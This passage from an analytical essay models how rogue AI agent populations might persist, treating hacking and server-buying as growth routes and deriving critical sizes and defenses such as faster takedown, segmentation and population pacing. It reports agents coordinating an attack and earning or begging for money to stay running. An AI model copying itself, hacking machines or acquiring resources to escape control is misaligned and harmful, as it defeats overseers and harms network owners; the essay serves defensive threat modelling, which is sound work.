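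The number of species seems to depend more on the resources than on which organisms are present. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) reports that Avida communities reduced to a single organism eventually regained the same average number of species. Similarly, removing most agents from a market might not permanently reduce the number of agent types if the same kinds of work remained and the survivors could adapt.

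### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, and Avida runs also begin with a working replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random programs that could not copy themselves. The programs could rewrite each other when they interacted. In several simple programming languages, self-copying programs tended to appear, even without added random mutations or rewards for any particular behavior.

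The first self-copying program may arise by chance more easily than one might expect. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in the language Lisp. But these programs needed only to copy a short piece of code in a system that would run it. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter, the software that runs the programs in *Computational Life*, stayed fixed. A program that bought its copies would also have to earn money and rent a server, so these experiments provide little evidence of how likely such a program is to arise by accident.

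Language models can now write programs for such worlds. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used them to evolve Core War warriors over successive rounds, with each new warrior competing against all the earlier ones. The warriors became more generally robust, and those from independent runs came to behave similarly even though the runs had produced different opponents.

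This suggests that some strategies work against many kinds of rival, including ones a warrior has never fought. It doesn't show how well the warriors would persist as a population, because Kumar and colleagues selected them for surviving battles, which a warrior can do without making many copies. The warriors also didn't contain the language model, so they couldn't redesign themselves during a battle as an AI worm might.

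### Processor time without prices or defenders

Researchers decide how much processor time is available in these worlds and which programs receive it. Avida gives programs extra time for performing logic functions that no customer needs, and does so for as long as the experiment runs. A program can't outbid its rivals for extra time or save money for a period without income. When more programs share Tierra's processor, each runs more slowly, but none faces a price it can't afford.

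Nobody tries to eliminate the population in Tierra or Avida. Tierra's reaper kills programs only to free memory, and Avida's organisms die mainly when newborns replace them. Core War programs do try to destroy each other, but both sides get the same number of turns, whereas defenders on a real network may have far more resources than the program they are trying to remove.

Creatures in Tierra share a fixed supply of processor time, so if a defender removed some of them, the survivors would reproduce faster. The ancestor needs 813 instructions to make a copy, so the population produces one new creature per 813 instructions, however many creatures there are. If a defender removed creatures at a rate per creature that held the population at 100, raising that rate tenfold would reduce the population to about ten. Each survivor would then have ten times as much processor time and would reproduce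 ten times as fast. Self-funding agents that already had as much paid work as they could do would not reproduce faster when others were removed.

Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Tierra's programs could run only on the simulated computer, because on a real one they were just data.

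## When a population must be large before it can grow

Removing creatures in Tierra helps the survivors, because each gets more processor time. But if agents help each other, removing some would make the rest less successful. Such a population may have a critical population size, below which it declines and above which it grows.

### Why numbers don't help independent copies

The simple worm and wallet models have no critical population size. If one copy can't replace itself before it is removed, neither can any of a thousand copies that work independently. A large worm population is slightly worse off than a small one, because it has used up more targets.

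Below the threshold, a larger starting population only takes longer to disappear. *Estimating the distribution of time to extinction of infectious diseases* (Aliee, Rock and Keeling, 2020) shows that the average time to extinction rises with the logarithm of the starting number. If each copy produces 0.08 new copies a day and defenders remove a tenth of all copies daily, a hundred copies last about 180 days on average and a thousand last about 295.

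A population that spreads by contact can need a minimum size to grow if contacts reinforce each other. Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, find that a critical mass appears when two exposures are more than twice as likely to infect someone as one exposure. In one of their examples, an outbreak that starts with 17.4 per cent of people infected dies out, while one that starts with 17.5 per cent eventually infects 90 per cent. Code Red's probes did not reinforce each other, because a machine either had the flaw or didn't. Probes by AI worms that share passwords might come closer to reinforcing each other.

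### Allee effects in animals

Ecologists call a benefit from numbers an Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a fish on its own. A weak Allee effect makes small populations grow more slowly. A strong one makes them shrink. A simple equation for a strong effect is

growth rate per head = g(1 − N_crit/N)

where g is the growth rate of a very large population and N_crit is the critical size.

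The gypsy moth is a well-documented example. Females of the European type can't fly, and males find them by scent, so in sparse populations many females never mate. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* (Vercken, Kramer and colleagues, 2011) used 12 years of trap records from the edge of the moth's range in the United States. Populations that occupied a larger area were more likely to survive to the next year. In most years, denser populations were also more likely to survive.

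Strong Allee effects are hard to find elsewhere. *Limited evidence for the demographic Allee effect from numerous species across taxa* (Gregory, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) compared five growth models using records of 1,198 populations, and a model with a critical size ranked first for only 13. *The Evidence for Allee Effects* (Kramer, Dennis and colleagues, 2009) found conclusive evidence of some Allee effect in 59 animal species, but no evidence of a critical density for most populations. This may be partly because populations don't stay near a critical size for long, so researchers have little chance to observe one.

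### Crawley and Tanaka's model

Prompted partly by the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, Crawley and Tanaka apply the idea to agents that add to their numbers by hacking. Their starting point is a population whose members work alone. Each makes one attempt per period, which succeeds with probability q and adds κ copies on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members. If τ is the length of a period,

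τ·dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ. If each success adds one copy (κ = 1) and a fifth of the population disappears each period (μ = 0.20), q must exceed 0.20.

Now suppose that all N copies work on one attempt together. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ copies for every existing member:

τ·dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The required probability, p_crit, is still μ/κ, but a large group may reach it when a small one can't.

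Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. They assume that each extra level of search solves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail, and that the work needed multiplies with each level. If useful work is proportional to the number of copies, every doubling of the population adds the same depth of search and so reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion:

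p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)·(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group that somebody has tested, N_ref is the size of that group, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref·[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, growth requires 20 per cent, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by 2.4 per cent. Reducing it from 0.90 to 0.80 takes nearly five doublings, which gives a critical size of about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would correctly conclude that they could not sustain themselves, but 500 of the same agents could grow.

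The figure of 463 applies to the average population. A typical population must be larger to grow, because a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. If a success adds one copy per member and a fifth of the copies disappear each period, the population multiplies by 1.8 after a success and by 0.8 after a failure. One success and four failures therefore leave it 26 per cent smaller. For a typical population to grow, p has to exceed about 0.275, which requires nearly 7,800 copies. The two thresholds are much closer if the gains and losses in each period are small.

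Random changes in the environment also make the critical size a less reliable guide. *Pushed beyond the brink* examines this for populations with a strong Allee effect and an upper limit on their size. Such a population is certain to die out eventually if a run of bad periods can bring it close to zero from any starting size. If the changes are too small for that, a population that starts large enough can persist.

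### How the assumptions affect the critical size

The table changes one part of the example at a time. The rows on how work grows are from Crawley and Tanaka, and the others follow from their formula.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| The group of 16 succeeds 15 per cent of the time | 90 |
| Growth requires a success rate of 25 per cent | About 2,930 |
| β is 0.069 | 88 |
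| β is 0.025 | About 1,780 |
| Work grows more slowly than the population (as N^0.72) | 1,714 |
| Work levels off in large groups | 550 |
| Large groups get in each other's way | 761, but populations above 2,610 decline |

If work levels off and β is below about 0.026, every population declines. In the last case, members might avoid the upper limit by splitting into separate groups.

The most important assumption is that resources are unlimited, so κ stays constant as the population grows. Suppose instead that κ falls linearly as copies fill the available machines. With room for 10,000 copies, additions would never quite match losses, so no population would grow. With room for 20,000, only populations between about 570 and 4,800 would grow. A limit far above 463 can still prevent growth because the success rate rises so slowly.

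The model also assumes that a success adds copies in proportion to the population, as it might if one break-in opened a network on which every member could start another copy. If a success made room for only 100 new copies, however many members took part, there would be no critical size, because even a single copy would gain more than it lost on average. The population would then level off at about 73.

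The fraction of the population lost may not stay constant either, because a larger population is easier to notice. If a success adds one copy per member, a rise of only two percentage points in that fraction with each doubling of the population would cancel almost all the benefit of collaboration, and the population would never reach a critical size.

A population may also need to be large before it can grow if defenders can remove only so many copies at a time. Suppose they remove 50 copies per period, the most they can, and the population would otherwise grow by a tenth. A population above 500 then grows and a smaller one shrinks, even though the copies don't collaborate. A critical size can therefore arise through deaths as well as births, and the models in *Cancer cell population growth kinetics at low densities* allow for either.

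Finally, κ has to be larger than μ, or the population shrinks even if every attempt succeeds. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a "toy theory" and do not claim that current agents are near a critical size.

### Do larger groups of agents succeed more often?

Some evidence supports a slow rise in success as groups grow. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents had six hours to rebuild five large programs from scratch. The programs passed an average of 19.3 per cent of tests with one agent and 28.8 per cent with 128. If this share were a probability of success, β would be about 0.026. On one program, 1,024 agents reached 55.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for 128.

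Crawley and Tanaka also fitted their formula to OpenAI's results on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, and found values of β between 0.025 and 0.069. The table uses these values, so the uncertainty in β alone changes the critical size twentyfold. Each fit uses only three group sizes, the largest of which is 16, and many other curves would fit just as well. Neither test required agents to start new copies.

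Collaboration can also make agents perform worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. Teams did up to 81 per cent better on financial analysis, which agents could divide up, but up to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks whose steps depended on each other. They tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent alone succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. However, teams and single agents had the same computing budget, whereas in Crawley and Tanaka's model each new copy brings its own computing power. These declines are therefore weaker evidence against the model than they seem.

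Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that these shared mistakes limit how much a group can gain by adding members.

Agents that earn money from customers may gain even less from working together. In simulated customer service, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability tested. Customers revealed their needs one message at a time, so the agents could not divide the work in advance.

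### Teams and populations

Even if collaboration helps, team size may matter more than population size. African wild dogs hunt and raise pups in packs. *Do social groups prevent Allee effect related extinctions?* (Angulo, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2013), a study in Zimbabwe, found that larger packs had larger litters and that pups survived best in packs of about 12. The total number of dogs in the area had no clear effect on litter size or pup survival, but the population averaged only 22 dogs, so the study could have missed such an effect. The distinction between team size and population size also applies to agents.

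In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 10,000 agents in separate teams of 16 would decline, because each team succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. A single team of 500 would grow. Defenders could therefore push a population below its critical size by cutting communication between agents, without removing any agents.

### Fixed costs shared by a fleet

Money can create a critical population size even when agents don't help each other with their work. Suppose a fleet pays F dollars a day for something it needs whatever its size, such as a coordinating server or a person who opens accounts. In the shared-fund version of the wallet model, this bill comes out of the money for new copies:

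dN/dt = [(r − c)N − F]/K − δN

The fleet grows only if

N(r − c − δK) > F

Each copy's income above break-even has to cover its share of the shared bill. In the earlier example, each copy earns $60 a day and needs $45 to break even, which leaves $15. If the shared bill is $1,500 a day, the critical size is 100 copies.

The growth rate per copy has the same form as under a strong Allee effect, with g equal to (r − c − δK)/K, or 1/60 per day. A fleet of 110 reaches 200 after about 138 days. A fleet of 90 falls to 50 after about 97 days. Below 50, its members can't pay the bill even if they stop buying copies.

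Outside funding can have a permanent effect here. When a population is below threshold at every size, a backer has to keep paying for new copies. In this example, though, a backer could stop after buying 150 copies for $135,000, because the population would then be large enough to grow on its own income.

The critical size disappears if copies can buy the shared service in small amounts. If each copy could rent it for $10 a day, break-even income would be $55, and a fleet of any size could grow on an income of $60. If the rent were $20 a day, no fleet could grow on that income. EternalSeedBox's nodes each pay for their own server, so they have no large shared bill that would create a critical size.

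### What small safety tests can miss

A test of 16 agents can show whether a thousand would sustain themselves if the copies act independently, but not if they collaborate. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but the largest group for which it has published results on cybersecurity tasks had 16.

Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming", in which developers test larger and larger groups of agents in controlled environments. Developers would measure how success at hacking or escaping rises with group size, how many new copies the stolen resources could support, and how quickly defenders would shut copies down. Crawley and Tanaka also propose "population pacing", in which developers increase the number of deployed agents gradually and keep it below the estimated critical size. Developers would repeat the estimate for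 each new model, because more capable agents need fewer collaborators.

One likely objection is that nobody could estimate the critical size accurately enough to use it as a limit. If a laboratory ran 100 trials with 16 agents and saw 10 successes, the true success rate could easily be 7 or 13 per cent. With everything else in the example unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,180 at 7 per cent and about 176 at 13 per cent. Tests with larger groups would reduce the need to extrapolate, but they are expensive, and more agents would escape if containment failed.

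The losses are also hard to measure in a laboratory, because they depend on how quickly defenders elsewhere find and remove copies. A company's 10,000 agents count as a population of 10,000 in the model only if they can communicate and would work together on spreading. A limit on the total number of agents could therefore be stricter than necessary, while a limit on how many can communicate with each other would address the collaboration directly.

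Shared fixed costs are easier to assess. A developer could measure income, running costs and the shared bill with a few agents, then use these figures to calculate the critical size, provided that income per agent stayed the same in a larger fleet.

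## How the threshold changes between the models, and when both routes operate

A worm dies out when there are too few vulnerable machines, and a self-funding population dies out when there is too little paid work. Each uses up the resource it depends on, so infection and purchase may be two versions of one process. If so, an agent that can both break into machines and rent servers has a single threshold, and new copies made by either route count towards it.

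### A worm as a consumer of machines

The chemostat equations describe a worm if vulnerable machines replace the nutrient and the removal rate δ replaces dilution. The growth rate becomes ηS/Ω, the number of machines a copy infects per day, and the worm's threshold, S* = δΩ/η, corresponds to R*. If people keep connecting new vulnerable machines, a faster supply supports more copies, but the number of vulnerable machines left uninfected stays at S*. Holt, Dobson and colleagues (2003), in *Parasite establishment in host communities*, treat a parasite's hosts as its resources and reach the same formula, the rate at which infections end divided by the rate of transmission.

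*A general consumer-resource population model* (Lafferty, DeLeo and colleagues, 2015) derives ten classic models from one set of equations, in which consumers search for a resource, attack it and then feed on it. In the chemostat model, food flows in and each consumer can feed many times. In the SIR model, each consumer feeds on a single host, and hosts that recover become resistant. In these terms, a probing worm is searching, an infected machine is feeding a copy, and a patched machine is resistant.

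The general model also puts a ceiling on the reproduction number, which the worm formula does not. Handling each item takes time, so a consumer's reproduction number levels off as its resource becomes more plentiful. If it levels off below 1, the consumer dies out however large the supply is. Code Red needed so little time per victim that the ceiling hardly mattered, but it could limit a slow AI worm. The AI model that ran on 15 TV boxes would need about 40 days to take over enough boxes for another copy. If its copies lasted less than 40 days on average, it would die out however many vulnerable boxes there were. Self-funding agents face the same problem when their break-even income is more than they could earn with unlimited work.

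Competition between worms should also follow the chemostat's rule. *Asymptotic behavior of an epidemic model with infinitely many variants* (2023) treats variants of a pathogen as competitors for one resource, the susceptible hosts. In *Coupled, multi-strain epidemic models of mutating pathogens* (2016), the fittest strain reduces the supply of hosts until unrelated strains can't sustain themselves. Strains that descend from the fittest one by mutation survive because it keeps producing them. An AI worm that rewrites its own code could likewise sustain weaker versions of itself that would die out alone.

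Experiments support the two models' thresholds less evenly than the mathematics does. Hansen and Hubbell could predict which bacteria would win in a chemostat from their break-even levels. For infections, *Experimental evidence of a pathogen invasion threshold* notes that the idea of a minimum host density rested on theory and indirect evidence, partly because field data are scarce and environmental conditions fluctuate.

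### What still separates infection from purchase

An infected machine supports one copy for as long as that copy lives, whereas an agent that finishes a job has to find another. In the job-market example, an agent at break-even completes three jobs a day, or 180 in an average lifetime, to pay its bills and replace itself once. The population therefore depends on customers posting new work every day.

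The supply of vulnerable machines may renew fully, partly or not at all. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host–Pathogen Spatial Dynamics* (2011) models consumers that kill their hosts and leave empty sites, which new hosts fill at an adjustable rate. With no regrowth, the model is equivalent to an SIR epidemic. With the fastest regrowth, it roughly resembles an SIS epidemic, but on one type of random network the critical transmission parameter was about 0.26 rather than 0.34. A consumer can return to an empty site only after a new host has filled it, whereas a recovered host in an epidemic model is already there. The threshold can therefore depend on how a resource renews as well as how fast.

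Running costs make the biggest difference when the resource disappears. Suppose there are 1,000 worm copies and 1,000 self-funding agents, and copies of both kinds last 60 days on average. If defenders patch every uninfected machine but don't clean infected ones any faster, about 607 worm copies are still running after 30 days. If all paid work stops instead, and each agent has enough money for 15 days, about 779 agents are left on day 15, when they all run out of money. An agent can wait for work to return only while its savings last, a limit that a worm without running costs doesn't have.

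Unlike worms, agents that rent servers also have to compete with every other buyer of computing power. But an agent with money can start a copy wherever a provider will sell it a server. A worm can only spread to machines it can reach, so it can run out of targets on one network while plenty remain on others.

### Which defenses work against which population

The effect of a defense on a population with outside funding is easiest to see from its budget. Suppose a backer spends B dollars a day on copies that earn nothing. Each copy costs c a day to run and δK a day to replace, so the budget supports

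N = B/(c + δK)

copies. The break-even income is therefore also what a backer has to pay to keep one copy in operation. With the earlier figures, that is $45 a day, and $4,500 a day supports 100 copies.

The table assumes that worms run on stolen machines at no cost and that bought copies run on rented servers.

| | Contact-driven spread | Bought reproduction with a fixed income per copy | Bought reproduction with a shared pool of work | Outside funding |
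|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What persistence requires** | More than S* = δΩ/η vulnerable machines | Income above c + δK | A resource pool that can exceed A* = h(c + δK)/(rmax − c − δK) | Continued funding, with no threshold |
| **Patching** | Leaves fewer targets | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| **Faster takedown** | Raises S* | Raises break-even income | Raises A*, but survivors find more work | Fewer copies for the same budget |
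| **Identity checks on buyers** | No effect | Raise K, and so break-even income | Raise K, and so A* | Fewer copies for the same budget |
| **Repeated seizure of funds** | No effect | Raises break-even income | Raises A* | Reduces the budget |
| **Dearer computing power** | No effect | Raises c, and so break-even income | Raises c, and so A* | Fewer copies for the same budget |
| **Fewer paid tasks** | No effect | Lowers income | Fewer copies, or none if the pool can't reach A* | No effect |

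Faster takedown is the only defense that affects all four populations. It affects them all because, as *When individual life history matters* shows, the break-even resource level rises with the death rate for any consumer that feeds faster when its resource is plentiful.

The size of the effect varies widely, though. If defenders cut the average life of Code Red's copies from one day to half a day, its reproduction number would fall from 43 to about 21, and it would still spread easily. In the wallet example, halving the average life would raise break-even income to $60, so a population whose copies earn $50 would die out. The backer's fleet and the agents that share a pool of work would each shrink by only a quarter.

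Seizing money once has less effect than readers might infer from the table, because a shared fund that buys a copy whenever it can holds little at any moment, and income soon refills it. If the authorities could instead keep taking a third of the surplus, break-even income would rise from $45 to $52.50. Identity checks are also limited, because a criminal may be able to buy a false identity. The price of that identity then becomes part of K, so the checks have less effect when false identities are cheap.

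Defenders can also make a resource less useful without removing it. Holt and colleagues describe inhibitory hosts, which absorb infectious particles but release too few to keep an infection going. Decoy machines could similarly absorb a worm's attacks. Code Red would waste only one probe on a decoy, but an AI worm might spend hours on it. If such a worm couldn't tell decoys from real targets, one decoy per real machine would halve its birth rate.

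### When copies can both infect and buy

The following condition is a new, unpublished extension of the worm and wallet models. Suppose that copies share a fund and are identical, so that each has the same income, costs, removal rate and ability to break into machines, however it began. Births from the two routes then add:

dN/dt = [ηS/Ω + (r − c)/K − δ]N

As long as copies can pay their running costs, the population grows if

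ηS/Ω + (r − c)/K > δ

Dividing by δ turns each term on the left into a reproduction number, one for infection and one for purchase. The population grows if their sum is above 1, even if each is below 1.

In the wallet example, copies cost $30 a day to run and $900 to create, and they last 60 days. Suppose they earn $37.50 a day, which is less than the $45 they need to persist by purchase alone. Each copy makes a profit of $450 over its lifetime, enough to buy half a new copy, so the bought reproduction number is 0.5. Suppose each copy also takes over a machine every 100 days on average, or 0.6 machines in its lifetime. To keep the copies identical, assume that those on stolen machines also cost $30 a day, perhaps because they pay an outside company for model calls.

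With purchase alone, the population halves about every 83 days. With infection alone, it halves about every 104 days. With both routes, the reproduction number is 1.1 and the population grows slowly, doubling about every 416 days. Anyone who tested only one of the two abilities would have concluded that the agents could not persist.

Epidemiologists add transmission routes in the same way. *Comparing alternative cholera vaccination strategies in Maela refugee camp* adds transmission between people to transmission through water. Holt and colleagues call two hosts substitutable when a parasite responds to a weighted sum of their numbers. The parasite may then invade a mixture of the two hosts even when neither would be enough alone. Vulnerable machines and income are substitutable in this sense for an AI agent, because more of one makes up for less of the other.

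Defenders only have to bring the sum below 1. In the example, they could do this by patching just over a sixth of the vulnerable machines, removing copies just over 10 per cent faster, or reducing income by slightly more than 4 per cent, from $37.50 to just under $36. The small cut in income is enough because most of the income goes on running costs, so the cut removes a fifth of the money for new copies. As agents become more profitable, the same percentage cut removes a smaller share of that money.

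Patching every machine would leave only the bought reproduction number of 0.5, so the population would die out. But if the copies earned $50 a day, their bought reproduction number would be 1.33, and they would keep multiplying without infecting anything.

Patching is also less effective than it first appears because copies that buy some of their replacements can keep infecting machines when fewer than S* are vulnerable. If the bought reproduction number is 0.5, the population can keep growing, partly through infection, until the number of vulnerable machines falls to half of S*. If the bought reproduction number is above 1, the population can grow even when vulnerable machines are extremely scarce, so there is no safe level.

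Some diseases behave like this. *Outside-Host Growth of Pathogens Attenuates Epidemiological Outbreaks* (Merikanto, Laakso and Kaitala, 2012) models a bacterium that infects farmed fish but can also grow outside them. In the model, growth outside the fish keeps a high proportion of them infected and can drive them extinct.

A second route may help only temporarily if its resource doesn't renew, as when cleaned machines become immune and nobody connects new vulnerable ones. In the example, growth stops once the number of vulnerable machines has fallen by a sixth, because infection then adds only 0.5. The copies already running use up more machines, and the population declines. Infection could still have a lasting effect if it carried a fleet with high shared costs past the critical size above which it could grow by purchase alone.

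Infection also makes rogue agents better competitors for paid work. The agents in the example replace 60 per cent of their losses by breaking into machines, so they can keep their numbers steady on $36 a day instead of $45, and their A* falls from 1,000 open jobs to about 670. Lawful services that break even at $30 would still exclude them. To match those services, rogue agents would have to replace all their losses by infection.

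### Why the routes may not add up so neatly

The sum of 1.1 depends on the shared fund. If each copy kept its own wallet, it would need 120 days to save $900, and most copies would not last that long. The reproduction number from purchases would be 0.16. It would still add to the number from infection, because a copy that infects a machine keeps its savings, but the total would be 0.76 and the population would shrink.

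The calculation also assumes that breaking into machines doesn't interfere with earning. If it takes up a tenth of a copy's working time, and income falls by a tenth to $33.75, half as much money is left for new copies after the running cost. The bought reproduction number then falls to 0.25 and the total to 0.85, so the population would die out. An agent with spare time between jobs would lose less income. *Optimizing Hybrid Spreading in Metapopulations* examines this kind of trade-off for infections that divide limited time, energy or money between local and long-distance spread.

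Purchase can also depend on vulnerable machines. Patching raises the price of pay-per-install infections, so it weakens both routes for a botnet that buys them. However, the botnet's copies may be nearly identical, since they all run on hacked computers at the computer owners' expense.

Smominru could perhaps have used both routes. Its machines spread the malware themselves and earned about 1.6 cents a day each. A machine that lasted a week could have paid for about 1.6 more at the seven cents ruzki charged for its cheapest installs. That price is from four years later, and the cheapest machines may have earned less than average. Still, the comparison suggests that mining income could have contributed a lot to the botnet's growth if the operators had spent it on installs.

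### When stolen and rented copies differ

A stolen machine usually costs an agent nothing to run on, but its owner may soon notice. Copies on stolen machines and rented servers then have different reproduction numbers, and simple addition no longer gives the overall number. Epidemiologists handle such cases with a next-generation matrix, a table showing how many new infections of each type a single infection of a given type produces. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, explains that the overall reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the number of infections eventually multiplies from one generation to the next.

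Let a rented copy pay for B₁ rented copies in its lifetime and take over C₁ machines. Let a copy on a stolen machine pay for B₂ rented copies and take over C₂ machines. If B₁ and C₂ are both below 1, so that neither type can sustain itself alone, the population grows only if

C₁B₂ > (1 − B₁)(1 − C₂)

The left side measures how strongly the two types support each other, and the right side measures how far each falls short of replacing itself. If the types are identical, the condition reduces to the earlier rule that the two reproduction numbers must add up to more than 1.

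Suppose rented copies still have B₁ = 0.5 and C₁ = 0.6. Copies on stolen machines also earn $37.50 a day and break into machines at the same rate, but they pay no running costs and last only 15 days. Over its lifetime, each one earns $562.50, so B₂ is 0.625, and breaks into 0.15 machines.

A rented copy still produces 1.1 new copies, but a copy on a stolen machine produces only 0.775. Starting from 100 rented copies, the next generation has 110, and the three after that have about 102, 99 and 95. The reproduction number is 0.96, so the population dies out. Brouwer gives a similar example, in which one type of infection produces an average of 1.2 new infections but there is no outbreak, because some of the new infections are of a type that spreads poorly.

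Free computing power helps only if the copies survive long enough to use it. In this example, copies on stolen machines have to last about 17 days for the population to hold steady. If they lasted 60 days, as copies on rented machines do, the reproduction number would be about 1.8. Early success in breaking into machines can therefore mislead if nobody measures how long the new copies survive.

The routes can also depend on each other completely. For example, rented servers might only break into machines, and the stolen machines might only mine cryptocurrency to pay for more servers. Neither type then directly produces its own kind, so B₁ and C₂ are zero and the population grows only if C₁B₂ is above 1. If a server takes over 20 machines and each machine earns 4 per cent of the cost of another server, every server leads to 0.8 more, or 1.2 more if each machine earns 6 per cent.

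Malaria has the same structure, because mosquitoes infect people and people infect mosquitoes. Brouwer shows that counting only human infections gives the product of the two numbers, while counting infections in both people and mosquitoes gives the square root of that product. Both measures cross 1 at the same point. In the mining population, patching every machine would also stop purchases, since the rented servers have no income of their own.

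### When money buys a way in

An agent could also buy stolen passwords or access to a company's network, then spread through that network by infection. Suppose access costs $1,000 and the agent takes over 20 machines there, about as many as the AI worm did in the company-network experiment. If each machine earns $40 in profit before its owner removes the copy, the network brings in $800, enough for 0.8 of another purchase. With 30 machines, it would bring in $1,200, and the population could grow.

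Neither route would work alone here. A worm that can't leave the network eventually runs out of machines, and buying access to a single machine would bring in only $40 for every $1,000 spent. Combining the two routes multiplies the number of machines reached by the profit from each, rather than adding them.

The worm Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, shows how two ways of spreading can support each other, although it didn't pay for access. It probed random addresses across the internet as well as computers on its own and neighboring networks. Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2015), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, analyzed traffic it sent to unused addresses on the first day. They estimate that it used random probing about 89 per cent of the time, but 84 per cent of new infections occurred on or near networks that already had an infection. They conclude that random and local probing would each have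 been highly ineffective alone. Random probes reached new networks, where local probes then found many victims.

The estimate probably overstates local spread, because Zhang and colleagues attributed a new infection to local probing whenever the same network already had an infected machine, though a random probe could have caused it. But the basic mechanism doesn't depend on the exact shares of local and random probing.

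Dividing networks into isolated segments would achieve much of what patching would against an agent that buys its way in. If segmentation cut the number of machines the agent reached from 30 to 20, its reproduction number would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, even if every machine remained vulnerable. Raising the price of access from $1,000 to $1,500 would have the same effect.

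## What self-funding AI agents have earned and spent

An agent needs money to buy servers or access to a company's network. In the wallet example, each copy costs $30 a day to run and has to earn $45 a day for the population to hold steady. In the best-documented field trial, an agent that reported a budget of $30 a day earned an average of 63 cents.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of rogue replication in November 2024. It estimated what self-funding agents might earn and saw no decisive barrier to large populations of them, but gave the threat lower priority than others. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a broader aim of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains METR's 2026 study of whether AI agents could run without permission inside AI companies. Such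 an agent would use the company's computing power, so it would need no income.

### Six agents with $600 each

In spring 2026, a team in Japan gave six AI agents $600 each and no assigned task (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026, *OpenLife*). Every call to a language model reduced an agent's balance, and an agent with nothing left would count as dead. None earned enough to keep itself running before its money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid each agent $15 a day, and they were still keeping all six alive in mid-June.

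One agent, Sami, published a collection of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. The researchers count this as the first money any of the agents earned outside tasks the team had assigned.

Sami's own blog gives different figures. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) reports a budget of $30 a day and one paid job, building a bot for a client in the second week. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it is probably the total budget rather than actual spending. By the researchers' figures, Sami would have received only about $1,140 by day 79. Their paper doesn't mention the $50, perhaps because they regarded the job as one they had assigned.

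On either set of figures, Sami earned less than 5 per cent of what it cost, and the researchers paid the rest. They also created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. In a post from its first week, sami (2026) describes joining Their Inc., a company Masumori also belongs to.

In a more dramatic version of the story that spread online, five agents ran out of money while Sami supported itself by freelancing. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports this version, but it relies on one thread on X and warns readers to treat the details carefully. Some agents may have stopped after mid-June, but the income that Sami and the researchers reported up to then was far too small to support any of them.

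### Why Sami earned so little

Sami tried at least five ways to earn money, and all of them failed within the first 40 days. The programming site dev.to banned its account after about a month of regular articles, and a similar Japanese site suspended its account too. A third site limited how often Sami could post. Clients on one marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids, and it received no work on another.

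The marketplaces were also tiny. Early in the trial, sami openlife (2026) reported in *Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026?* that NEAR AI Agent Market had 931 agents and 2,700 jobs, with a total volume of $16,300, or about $6 a job. Divided equally, that would keep the 931 agents running for 14 hours at $30 a day each.

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. The agents' software was at first poorly suited to long periods of self-directed work, and the internet gave them almost no way to earn. The researchers improved the software during the trial, but the agents still depended on the allowance. The team found that models can handle assigned tasks well but are much worse at finding tasks that would keep them running.

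The agents' original instructions told them not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. In late April the researchers removed this rule, along with a habit of staying silent when idle, and the agents began doing far more on their own initiative. They still didn't earn enough to cover their operating costs, so a lack of initiative doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

### Other attempts to earn money

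Agents have done better when they already had an audience. In 2025, agents in the AI Village, a project in which the public watches AI agents pursue goals, made $200 selling their own merchandise. People could not advise them through the chat then, but the customers were often viewers. A self-funding agent without an audience would have to find customers another way.

Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. That is nearly $29 a day, almost enough to cover Sami's stated budget, but only about ten cents a post. A week is too short to show whether the income would last, especially since dev.to banned Sami after a month.

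Other agents have asked for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents on a platform called iLands sent to the news site Futurism in six weeks. Many offered to write articles. One agent, Yun, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and that its service had received no orders in 26 days. These figures come from an appeal for money, so they may not be accurate. Tangermann saw no point in paying for articles that ChatGPT could write for free.

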